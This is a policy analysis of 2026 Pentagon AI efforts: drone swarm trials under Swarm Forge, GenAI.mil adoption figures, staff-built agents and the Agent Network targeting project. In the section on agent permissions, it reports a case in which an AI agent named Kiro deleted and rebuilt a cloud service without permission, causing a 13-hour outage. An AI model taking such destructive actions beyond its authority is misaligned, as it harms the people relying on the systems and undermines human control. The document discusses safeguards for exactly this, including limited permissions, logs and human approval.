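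A defence official told DefenseScoop that a single operator had commanded three different types of FPV drone through a common communication system. Auterion (2026) similarly describes one operator directing three strike drones at three separate targets. Kraken Kinetics supplied warheads designed to pierce heavy armour. The difference between counts of four drones and three is probably the leader drone, which may not have carried a warhead.

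It is less clear who did what. The official said that special operations forces, Air Force bomb-disposal personnel and Marines had participated. Auterion said in its release that airmen, soldiers, sailors and Marines "observed" the operation. Defense and Munitions, a trade magazine, printed almost the same text, but with the word "conducted". The published accounts do not identify the operator. This matters because Swarm Forge is supposed to find out what troops can do with a swarm, and a company's own expert can complete a demonstration that a Marine with a week's training could not.

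The role of AI is also uncertain. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the swarm had used AI, the official did not specify. DefenseScoop said the drones appeared to be using Nemyx. The main evidence that the project's first showpiece used AI comes from Auterion, which sells the software and says it flew the drones autonomously to their targets.

Three hits in one attempt are weak evidence of reliability. If each drone had an independent 50% chance of hitting, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three hit. Auterion's release nonetheless describes swarm tactics as "operational, not theoretical". It also calls the setting a "contested, operationally realistic environment", but DefenseScoop's report mentions no jamming and no defenders. The targets were inflatable tanks, which armies use as decoys, so hitting them in battle would be a failure.

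The demonstration showed that one person can set off several near-simultaneous strikes with small, cheap drones of different types. The live explosives were the main novelty, since Auterion had already flown much larger swarms without them. The official claimed only that it was the first such swarm "on U.S. soil". DefenseScoop noted that Israel had reportedly used a drone swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021.

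Getting permission to hold the event may have been as much of an achievement as the flying. Nathan Ecelbarger is president of the U.S. National Drone Association, which organises drone contests between the services and helped run the event. He told DefenseScoop that "restrictions and red tape" had prevented this kind of test at many US bases, and he praised Camp Blanding's leaders for their help. The pace-setting projects are meant to remove obstacles such as limited range access for everyone else. Ecelbarger also thought that finding out how many drones one person can handle would require field tests with explosives, not work "on paper or powerpoint". That is a good argument for Crucibles, as long as someone records the results.

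### Crucible 2 and the missing results

The CDAO held the competition's main event, Crucible 2, at Camp Blanding too. On 2 June it announced that 25 companies would take part, chosen from a record 133 submissions. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, gave the dates as 22 to 26 June and listed the CDAO's partners as Special Operations Command, Army Special Operations Command, the DIU and the "U.S. Naval Drone Association", presumably a slip for Ecelbarger's National Drone Association.

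The 25 companies include Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, and well-known younger firms such as Anduril, Palantir, Shield AI and Germany's Helsing. Auterion took part again. Many of the others, such as Ark Robotics, Chord Robotics and Nokturnal AI, are little known outside the field. The short application therefore brought in small firms, but it also admitted several companies that did not need it to reach the Pentagon. Not all 25 flew. Jamison wrote that participants would "either perform demonstrations or observe", but did not say which companies would do which.

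#### What was Crucible 1?

The number implies an earlier event, most likely the January strike. That took place at the same base with some of the same participants, and the defence official called it part of Swarm Forge. But Auterion called it only "an early preview" of the programme, and DefenseScoop did not use the name Crucible for it. The National Drone Association also held a "Drone Crucible Competition" at Camp Blanding from 4 to 6 December 2025. *Army Drone Team advances tactics at drone crucible competition* (Herlick, 2025) describes the Army team's part in it as a contest of flying skill, and does not connect the event to Swarm Forge. The CDAO may have borrowed the association's name for such events.

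If the January strike was Crucible 1, it was a poor model for the competition. A handful of companies took part in a prepared demonstration more than two months before the CDAO invited the rest of the industry to apply.

#### What happened in June

Almost all public accounts of Crucible 2 predate it. One exception is a September release by Lockheed Martin (2026), which is mostly about another exercise. In one sentence, the company writes that it demonstrated its Lion Swarm Autonomy software at the June Crucible and that this showed the software's ability to "successfully deliver both offensive and defensive capabilities". It does not say how many drones flew, what they flew against, how often they failed or who operated them.

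The same release describes a different test in more detail than anything public about Crucible 2. At T-REX, an experimentation event where companies try out new equipment, Lockheed Martin launched a defensive swarm from a truck to block a group of hostile drones. The swarm formed a three-dimensional wall in the hostile drones' path and moved with them. Two drones in the swarm temporarily lost their connection, but the wall remained effective. This is a seller's account of its own product, though it does report a failure and its outcome.

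The CDAO does not appear to have published a list of winners, the value of any award or the name of a unit that has received a package. It is also unclear how many participants were to receive awards. In the solicitation, the CDAO expected the Crucible to narrow the field, but Jamison wrote before the event that the selected participants "will be placed on contract to continue Swarm Forge efforts", which suggests that all 25 would receive something. Both could be true if everyone received a small agreement and a few received larger ones.

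A quarterly schedule would have put further Crucibles around September and December, but these also seem to be missing from the public record. The CDAO may have held one in private, which would not be unusual for work with special operations forces, or the schedule may have slipped. The office's reorganisation in the autumn makes a delay plausible.

Crucible 2 ended 13 days before the memo's 9 July deadline for a first demonstration by transition-partner users. Special Operations Command and its Army component helped to organise the event, so Swarm Forge may have met the deadline if special operations troops, rather than the companies' engineers, ran the swarms. Kane and Chaudhry say the department as a whole missed that deadline.

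### What a trial on a range can establish

A field trial is better evidence than a presentation. Wind, dust, dead batteries and confused operators expose faults that nobody finds in a laboratory, and troops can tell engineers on the spot that a control is useless. Field trials probably have no substitute for developing tactics. But a company or an official is wrong to treat a trial as proof that a weapon will work in war.

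Jamming is the clearest example, since the CDAO made resistance to it a requirement. The signals that disrupt drones also interfere with aircraft guidance and mobile phone service, so the US military can use them only in very particular circumstances, Defense One (2026) explained in April. Testers in the US have recently tried to bring counter-drone trials closer to conditions in Ukraine. In one trial, they flew drones that used directional antennas, frequency hopping or fibre-optic cables, as well as drones that operators in Colorado controlled over the mobile network against targets in Florida. Defense One described this as a big departure from normal practice. A Crucible at Camp Blanding faces the same legal and physical limits, so a swarm that works under the jamming allowed there might not work under the Russian army's.

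If a swarm learns in the field, adjusting its thresholds and behaviour during missions, the version a unit uses in its third month will differ slightly from the one that passed the trial. *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Guertin, Schmidt and Robert, 2026) treats testing as a dilemma for software-based weapons generally. A 90-day package makes the problem acute because there is little time to repeat a trial after each change, and Hegseth has also cut the department's independent office for weapons testing.

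A successful swarm would not by itself prove that Swarm Forge works, because companies can also reach the Pentagon through other programs. In May the Pentagon chose Shield AI's Hivemind software to coordinate groups of LUCAS low-cost, one-way attack drones, according to a company announcement reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). Shield AI was also on the list for Crucible 2, but this selection came a month before that event. If Hivemind appears in combat units next year, it will be at least partly because of LUCAS.

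### Drone Dominance

Swarm Forge is easy to confuse with the Drone Dominance Program, a much larger effort that also invites companies to compete on military bases. Unlike Swarm Forge, Drone Dominance buys drones. The DIU runs the program, which started in 2025 and is meant to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027, most of them cheap one-way attack drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports the results of the program's second competition.

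| | Swarm Forge | Drone Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | CDAO | DIU |
| Main object | Software and tactics for coordinated groups | Large numbers of cheap attack drones |
| Field event | Crucible | Gauntlet |
| Results made public | A company's general statement about June | Sorties, distances and rankings |
| Orders | None announced | About 30,000 after Gauntlet 1, about 60,000 planned after Gauntlet 2 |

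Of the gaps the CDAO identified, Drone Dominance addresses the lack of inventory and Swarm Forge the lack of doctrine. Swarm Forge also covers the software that would let a few people operate many drones. This division makes sense if the drones the department buys can run that software. If they can't, the shared swarm system is of limited use, and a unit with thousands of new drones still needs a pilot for each, which is the manpower problem Meier described.

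The Gauntlets are also an example of useful reporting, because outsiders can see from the figures that the first round went badly and the second went better. In Gauntlet 1, only 24 per cent of the drones reached 10 kilometres. At Gauntlet 2, at Fort Carson in Colorado, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, and all 11 types that officials tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. Officials also published a ranking, and some well-known participants were not on it. Auterion, for example, entered the deep-strike contest but did not make the leaderboard. That does not refute its claims about swarms, because the Gauntlet compared drones and their performance in strikes, not the ability to coordinate a group.

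These publications make secrecy a less likely explanation for the department's silence about Crucible 2. The department released range figures and failure rates for weapons it is about to buy in bulk, so it could presumably release the number of swarms that completed their missions in June without revealing how they did it.

Another set of contests, Top Drone, focuses more on people and skills. In September the Pentagon picked the National Drone Association to run it (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its ‘Top Drone’ competitions*). Officials value such competitions for testing equipment, spreading tactics and spotting talent. The association is now involved in both Top Drone and Swarm Forge, so lessons could pass between them even without a formal arrangement.

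### Autonomous Warfare Command as a possible customer

On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced a plan for a command that would bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026). It might eventually take over work like Swarm Forge's. The command does not exist yet, despite the article's headline, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress.

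The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers defeated a larger French army in heavy armour. Its chief executive is Owen West, the DIU's director on leave, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had developed uncrewed systems for naval special forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule that they issued on 30 November:

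- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics;
- by 31 December, discuss with Congress the command's powers to buy equipment and to act in some respects like a military service;
- by 7 January 2027, send President Trump a candidate for its first permanent commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can begin its work.

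West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could presumably use those existing powers to set up a smaller organisation.

The command's approved mission resembles Swarm Forge's on a larger scale. It is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces, and to adapt them quickly. Unlike the CDAO, it would have a four-star headquarters, a say in people's careers and possibly its own authority to buy. A swarm package needs an owner of this sort after the 90 days are over. The command and Swarm Forge are also connected through West, who led the DIU when it helped to organise Crucible 2.

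The link between Swarm Forge and the new command is still an inference. Vincent's account of the November schedule does not mention Swarm Forge, and no public document seems to name the command as a recipient of the project's packages. The command could just as easily start its own competitions and let the CDAO's lapse. It will not be ready for any handover before October 2027, more than a year after Crucible 2, so the special operations forces that helped the CDAO launch the project are more likely to be its first users.

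## GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents: usage figures and contracts

GenAI.mil is a website on the department's unclassified network where staff ask commercial AI models to search, summarise and draft documents. The CDAO opened it on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model, according to the office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The site had more than a million users within two months of opening. Hegseth's memo adopted the service a month after it opened, so its early growth is little evidence of the memo's effect.

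Some staff at first wondered whether the site was genuine, but posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth reassured them, Joint Base San Antonio reported on its website. In the email, Hegseth told all staff to start using the site at once and to work with AI every day, as they would with a "teammate", Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

By 2 February 2026, all the military services but one had chosen GenAI.mil as their AI platform (DefenseScoop, 2026). The exception was the Coast Guard, which normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (Potomac Officers Club, *Agent Network*, 2026). *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (DefenseScoop, 2026) confirms that the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all chosen it by April. The CDAO has since moved other tools to the site. In June it moved GAMECHANGER,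 a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and said it did so because every employee can open GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026).

### New models and the 30-day rule

In December 2025 officials said that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. Claude was never added, because of a dispute between Anthropic and the department over limits on its use. ChatGPT and Grok were both added on 31 August 2026, almost nine months after the site opened.

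OpenAI had announced its part in February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Work on a version for controlled unclassified information began that month, and in June a company official expected it in "early July", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defence official who had taken part in such preparations called them "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the separate environment this requires, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out.

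ChatGPT's arrival is the best public test of Hegseth's rule that the CDAO should make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that the new service ran "5.4 Terra" and that GPT-5.6 Terra would come "soon". OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 model on ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). It made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, according to Polinder (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*. The arithmetic is simple:

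- The department's staff received a model that had been public for 179 days.
- Its successor had been public for 53 days and was still missing. To meet the 30-day limit, it would have had to arrive by 8 August.

OpenAI introduced the name "Terra" only with GPT-5.6, so Vincent's source may have been using the version label loosely. The delay would still be well over a month on any plausible reading.

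The US government had already examined GPT-5.6 by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reports that OpenAI first restricted the model to selected partners under government pressure, and that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests. Those tests evidently did not replace the Pentagon's own preparations. They presumably concerned the model's dangers, while the Pentagon also had to secure the servers and data around it.

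The rule is hardest to meet for a first launch, because the agencies have to build and test a new environment. An update inside an existing environment should take less time, so the date GPT-5.6 reached GenAI.mil would be a fairer measure, but the department does not seem to have published it. Officials also tend to announce Gemini and Grok without version numbers, so the same calculation can't be done for them. So far there is one clear miss and no documented case of the department meeting the rule.

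### Classified networks

All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers only unclassified data. In May, Mapes described a plan to extend GenAI.mil to "IL6 and IL7", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). By IL7 he presumably meant Top Secret.

The plan had still not been carried out four months later. James Mazol, Emil Michael's deputy, said on 22 September that "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to the SIPRNet (Secret) and JWICS (Top Secret) networks and to special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with a Top Secret clearance (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). GenAI.mil therefore still fell well short of what Hegseth had promised in the memo.

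People on classified networks get some AI models through routes other than GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) explains in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that suppliers, security levels and deployment methods differ between GenAI.mil and classified systems. In the same article, Michael said that users of the Maven Smart System had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others for classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). CamoGPT, one of the older military tools, works with Secret information but cannot search the web, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* by SOAA, an advocacy group for special operations troops.

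Hegseth promised that GenAI.mil would give everyone a general assistant. Leading commercial models now run on classified networks, but giving Maven analysts a model within one specialised system does not fulfil that promise. A personnel officer who handles Secret files but never uses Maven does not benefit from the model inside it.

### Counting the users

Officials' most recent figures contradict each other. Mazol said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher figure to another senior official, apparently Stanley. The number of people who used the site in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol may have quoted an old total, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026)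 had reported nearly the same number on 2 July. The two million could also refer to visits, not people. The lower figure is safer because it fits the earlier series.

Reporters have also confused total users with daily users. On 12 June, DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported Michael's count of 1.5 million people who used the platform. Three days later, Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) described the same 1.5 million as daily users. Mazol later estimated the number of near-daily users at only a third of that figure.

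| Date in 2026 | Reported users | Share of three million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | 37% | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | 40% | DefenseScoop |
| 4 May | More than 1.3 million | 43% | Washington Examiner |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | 50% | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | More than 1.6 million | 53% | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | 57% | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | 57% | Harper |
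| 24 September | More than 2 million, in one week | 67% | Graham |

Growth was uneven. More than a million people tried the site in its first eight weeks, when the posters and Hegseth's email were new, but only about 100,000 joined in the next eleven. The number of users then rose by nearly half a million between late April and the start of July. If Mazol's figure was up to date, growth stopped over the summer, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok hardly changed that. If Graham's figure counts people, the number of users surged in September.

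The percentages in the table are rough. Some officials count only military and civilian personnel in the three million, while others include contractors, who can also use the site. If the user count includes contractors and the three million does not, the percentages are too high. A running total of everyone who has ever logged in also includes people who have since left the department.

Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. Constantin applies that number to the December launch instead, which makes the growth look almost twentyfold in six months. But according to SOAA, about 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an earlier chatbot for unclassified work, before the department shut it down at the end of 2025. Many of GenAI.mil's first users had probably just lost their previous tool, and some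 of them told reporters that the old one was better.

#### Regular use

Mazol estimated that half a million people were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. That is 29% of those who had tried the site and 17% of the three million. He did not explain how the department counts power users.

The number of prompts suggests that most people used the site lightly, at least until the summer. The CDAO reported in June that more than 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions of prompts" in six months. Even a hundred million prompts would average about 60 per person, or roughly two a week. Half a million people sending two prompts every working day would reach that total in 20 weeks, so either the site had fewer daily users in June than in September, or many of them sent very few prompts.

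Staff are also under pressure to use the site. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary under Michael, said in April that employees were "pressurized to use it". One official told Vincent that subordinates must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. This may help people learn to use the tool, but it weakens usage as evidence that the tool is worth having. Someone who pastes in a finished memo to satisfy the boss counts as a user just like someone who saves a day of work. This is a serious problem because the department has orders to let usage help determine funding.

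Glassman did not expect usage to reach 100%, because the department employs many mechanics and others who do not sit at a computer. More usage is also not always desirable. In September, Stanley said that putting AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", referring to computing power. He wanted models of the right size for each job to reduce the cost of running them. Rewarding usage alone would push up both the demand for computing power and the running costs.

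### Evidence of better work

An unnamed Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write operations orders for the Southern Command region in about six weeks, when this usually takes nine to 12 months. An operations order tells each subordinate unit what to do, when and with what support. If the official's figures are right, the work took 85% to 88% less time than usual.

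This anecdote comes from an official with an interest in the programme. It may well be true, but the software's contribution is unclear. The corps also had outside help. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the GenAI.mil Task Force, a CDAO team that promotes the site, was working with the corps and the 82nd Airborne Division. A team of specialists and the attention of senior leaders could shorten a staff process even without a chatbot. Much of a nine-month process is also likely to be spent waiting for other headquarters to comment and commanders to approve, and faster drafting would not shorten those waits. Since many operations orders are classified, the staff may also have used GenAI.mil only for the unclassified parts.

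A proper comparison would need several orders of similar length and difficulty, some written with the tool and some without. Researchers would choose them in advance so that officials could not pick the best case afterwards. They would record calendar time and hours of staff work, including time spent checking and correcting the model's text. Experienced planners would grade the orders without knowing how they were produced. Errors that subordinate units found later would matter most, because writing an order faster does not make up for omitting a fuel delivery.

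Because its task force trains units at different times, the department could fairly easily choose at random which staffs go first and compare them with those still waiting. Glassman said that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and he likened the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. He is right that the full benefit is hard to measure, but the department can measure the time and quality of a recurring report, and Hegseth's memo requires the CDAO to measure mission impact.

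Glassman gave the example of a report to Congress that a downsized team wrote with GenAI.mil in about a week. The team told him it was the best they had produced in five years. He did not identify the report, and the assessment of its quality was the team's own.

By contrast, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil has no API, which would let other software use its models, and that it does not work inside the email inbox. This comparison is no more rigorous than the Army one, but it suggests that connecting a model to the programs people work in may matter as much as the model's quality.

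### Agent Designer

GenAI.mil began to offer more than chat on 10 March 2026, when Google added Agent Designer to its Gemini service there (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Employees can build an agent without programming by describing a task in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can draw on several data sources, and staff can share them with colleagues. The document's examples include writing after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and turning images into memos.

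*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that staff had built more than 103,000 agents by mid-April, in less than five weeks by an official's count. Staff had used the agents in 1.1 million sessions, and the average at that point was about 180,000 sessions a week. A session is one person using one agent once.

The total works out at about 11 sessions per agent since launch, and the weekly average at fewer than two per agent. A few popular agents account for thousands of sessions each, so many of the others must be nearly idle. Use may also have been declining, because 1.1 million sessions in five weeks is about 220,000 a week, more than the current average. People probably built an agent to see how the tool worked, tried it a few times and stopped using it, so the 103,000 agents probably include more experiments than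 working tools. By June the CDAO was referring to "hundreds of thousands" of agents, without saying how many people still used them.

Agent Designer is a feature of Gemini on GenAI.mil. As far as the public record shows, it is not formally part of Enterprise Agents, and the department's launch notice does not mention that project. The two clearly overlap, since Agent Designer makes it easy for anyone to build an agent and Enterprise Agents is supposed to work out how to build and use agents well.

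### The Enterprise Agents playbook

In describing Enterprise Agents, Hegseth called for a "playbook" for building and deploying agents quickly and securely, but he did not define its contents. A useful playbook would list the tasks that suit an agent and the approved data connections it may use. It would also include standard tests, rules on what an agent may do without asking, a named owner for each agent, and instructions for switching an agent off. Most of this is ordinary management, and writing it down once would save hundreds of offices from working it out separately.

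The department has not published such a document, and officials still seemed to be at an early stage in September, when Stanley said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and how to map the work they would do. It has also not named a project leader. The closest candidate was David Jin, but the CDAO listed him as acting head of the whole enterprise area, which also includes GenAI.mil.

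The only contract clearly connected to the project is a one-year prototype agreement with Agile Defense, a technology contractor, with an initial value of $2 million. The company won it through Tradewinds, the CDAO's system for buying AI, according to its announcement, carried by AI Spectrum India. Agile Defense is to design and build agent workflows for the CDAO's enterprise branch and lead the teams that deploy them, to assess whether they help in real operations. The initial $2 million would pay for eight specialists for a year, assuming roughly $250,000 each. The 2025 agreements with the four model developers each had a ceiling of $200 million, a hundred times that amount.

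The award can still matter, because writing a playbook takes a few good teams more than a large budget. Its purpose also fits Enterprise Agents well, but the announcement names only the CDAO's enterprise branch, so the connection to the project is an inference. No results are public yet.

In a second, more loosely related procurement, the Army and the CDAO asked companies in February for AI coding tools that the department's software developers could use everywhere, MeriTalk reported. Some would write, test and deploy code in several steps "with human oversight". The tools would help professionals build better agents, but officials did not present the purchase as part of Enterprise Agents.

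### One task, step by step

A routine job shows what a playbook would have to settle. Suppose an Army depot has a local rule on who may drive government vehicles, and an employee has to bring it into line with current department policy. An agent could do much of the work:

1. **Set-up.** The employee describes the job and uploads the local rule. The agent gets permission to read the policy library and one folder, and to write only in a draft file. It should never have wider access than the employee.
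2. **Search.** The agent looks for policies on government vehicles. A log records its queries and the version of every document it opens, because a cancelled directive looks much like one still in force.
3. **Comparison.** The agent lists each conflict between the local rule and the policy, and quotes both passages. The employee checks the quotations against the originals and strikes out false conflicts. This is the first human approval.
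4. **Drafting.** The agent writes a new version of the rule. The log keeps this draft separate from the employee's later changes, so that a reviewer can see who wrote what.
5. **Signature.** A lawyer reviews the text, and the depot's commander signs it. The agent has no permission to sign.
6. **Publication.** The agent emails the new rule to staff and archives the old one. Before allowing this, the system itself checks for the commander's signature, without relying on the agent's word that it exists.

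The agent saves time mainly in the second, third and fourth steps. The lawyer and the commander may take as long as before, which is another reason to doubt that faster drafting alone can cut the time from nine months to six weeks.

Publishing carries a different kind of risk because the agent changes something outside its own draft. Breaking Defense describes a reported case at Amazon's cloud business in which an agent named Kiro chose to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again. It did not need human permission, and the result was a 13-hour outage. The equivalent at the depot would be an agent that archives every local rule on file. Limiting the agent's permissions would prevent this, however poor its reasoning.

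On GenAI.mil, an agent may have to stop after the fourth step. If it cannot work inside an inbox, as Vincent's official complained, the employee has to copy the draft and send it by hand. This is inconvenient, but it limits the damage a bad agent can do.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard if people stop paying attention. After 20 correct comparisons, the employee may approve the next one without opening the originals. A playbook could require occasional checks by a second person, or tests with planted errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

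### Governing agents that staff build themselves

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* paraphrases a department intelligence security official as saying that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official also saw "so many opportunities" in letting people build their own agents. The article is mainly about agents for military targeting, but the warning applies to office agents as well.

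Defense One also quotes Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, who thinks agents already do useful work and that the danger is a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". The leash and logbook correspond to the permissions and log in the depot example. Ownership may be the hardest of the three for the armed forces, whose members change posts every few years. For example, a sergeant might build an agent that the whole office comes to depend on, then move to another base. If the policy behind the agent then changed, nobody left in the office would know how to correct the agent.

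Officials reply that they have safeguards. Malpass, the deputy for intelligence, praised a test and evaluation team for "working tirelessly" on the safety and reliability of work that uses AI. An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that the agents' authorisation at Impact Level 5 shows they meet rigorous security controls, within "clear operational boundaries".

The authorisation is evidence about security, but it covers less than this answer implies. It shows that the platform is cleared to hold controlled unclassified information, not that an agent built by staff will, for example, read the right column of a spreadsheet. The testing team can examine the platform and the most popular agents, but hardly all the others. Spending one hour on each of the first 103,000 agents would occupy 50 people full time for a year, and staff have since built many more.

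The security official is probably right that nobody can govern each agent individually, but the department may not need to. An agent that summarises documents for the person who built it needs little more supervision than a spreadsheet. Checks could be stricter for agents shared with others, and stricter still for agents that can alter records or send messages. The platform could apply these checks automatically and disable any agent without a current owner. The department has not disclosed whether Agent Designer works this way. In its launch notice, the department advertised agents that staff could share with their teams "for immediate deployment", which leaves little time to check an agent before colleagues use it.

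## Agent Network: a launch announcement and its critics

On 25 June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a group of AI agents meant to monitor military data around the clock and offer commanders options, including targets to strike. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a six-paragraph press release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO leads the project with Indo-Pacific Command (which the release calls Pacific Command), Southern Command and European Command. Its foundations come from Palantir, whose command software underlies the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a start-up that makes software for coordinating agents.

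It is unclear what began that day, since Stanley had told a House subcommittee in May that his office had already launched all seven projects, and the release describes most of Agent Network's benefits in the future tense. The department probably announced the launch when it was ready to name its partners and contractors. The announcement came two weeks before the memo's deadline for a first demonstration by transition-partner users, but the release mentions no demonstration.

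### Maven and Lumbra

The Marine Corps describes the Maven Smart System as a platform that combines data from the services' command systems into one live view of the battlefield, which users see as a digital map. Image-recognition software helps users find targets, and they can use the same system to pass a target from the sensor that found it to the unit that will fire on it.

Maven is now one of the department's most important AI systems. In September Mazol, Michael's deputy, said it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Mazol attributed the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Stanley said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day). In March Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program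 of record, which he expected to give it stable funding (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to it (Vincent, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, 2026).

The strikes on Iran are evidence about Maven, not Agent Network, because the war began before Agent Network's June launch. Central Command, which reportedly relied heavily on Maven in the war, is also not one of Agent Network's three partners. It may have had little time for a new project during the war, but using the agents there would have been their hardest test.

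Maven had sped up targeting well before 2026. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which 20 people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. Maven's users still manually decide where to look and then combine what they find with information held by other teams. The department wants agents to take over much of this work. Perez, covering the launch for MeriTalk, reports that officials want to speed up tasks that now take "manual coordination across systems and teams", and to offer agents through a common network so that units don't have to build their own.

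Lumbra's part is to make many agents work together. Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, and Michael Hiebert, a former special forces infantry officer, founded the company in 2025. According to *Lumbra gets $25M in backing* (Wheatley, 2026), the company's platform, LumbraOS, lets an operator give different tasks to different AI models. A component called Nebula directs the agents and traces each claim in their output back to the original data so an expert can check it. StarChart links facts from separate datasets and labels how sensitive they are. Astrolabe tests agents before deployment, enforces rules on what they may do and monitors them for alarming behaviour afterwards.

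These are sensible functions for a system that suggests targets, but the evidence that they work is mostly commercial. Lumbra won a multimillion-dollar contract from an unnamed US intelligence agency two months after launching the platform, and its agents were running on a top-secret network within six months. This shows that a demanding customer trusted the software enough to install it, but not how often Nebula links a claim to the wrong source.

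### From a satellite image to a commander's screen

The department has only outlined the process, so this example is invented. Suppose a satellite image shows an empty shed that held a missile launcher yesterday, and a listening post has just intercepted a radio message from a nearby road.

| Step | In the example | Who does it, by the department's account |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Agents read the new image and the intercepted message | Agents, continuously |
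| Flag a development | They compare the image with yesterday's and report that the launcher is moving | Agents |
| Assemble options | They look up which forces are in range and draft choices: follow the launcher with a drone, jam its communications or strike it | Agents |
| Present | The options appear on the commander's screen | Agents, "within seconds" |
| Decide | The commander picks an option, asks for more information or rejects them all | The commander |
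| Carry out and assess | A unit acts, and someone checks the result | Not stated, except that agents do not strike "autonomously" |

Only one of the six steps, the most important, clearly belongs to a person. The department says in the release that commanders stay "in charge of every decision". But the agents have already shaped the commander's decision by selecting the empty shed as worth reporting and choosing which responses to put on the screen. If they left out the option of waiting until the launcher had passed through a village, the commander would have to think of it quickly and unprompted.

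Under the release's wording, agents that do not "autonomously select" targets could still narrow 400 possible targets to three, as long as a person makes the final choice. Perez's description of people in "supervisory roles" is looser still, because a supervisor might approve each option or might step in only when something looks wrong.

According to Perez, the first uses will include "predictive targeting", a term that does not appear in the release. It presumably means estimating where a target will be or what an enemy will do next. Such estimates could be very useful against mobile launchers, which rarely stay in one place. They are also harder to check than a launcher's current location, which a commander can confirm from a photograph.

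Continuous scanning also requires computing power, which Mazol called one of the department's biggest challenges, because work with classified data needs secure machines and cannot simply move to a commercial data centre. The agents may therefore have to watch only a few chosen feeds, or check them at intervals rather than "continuously".

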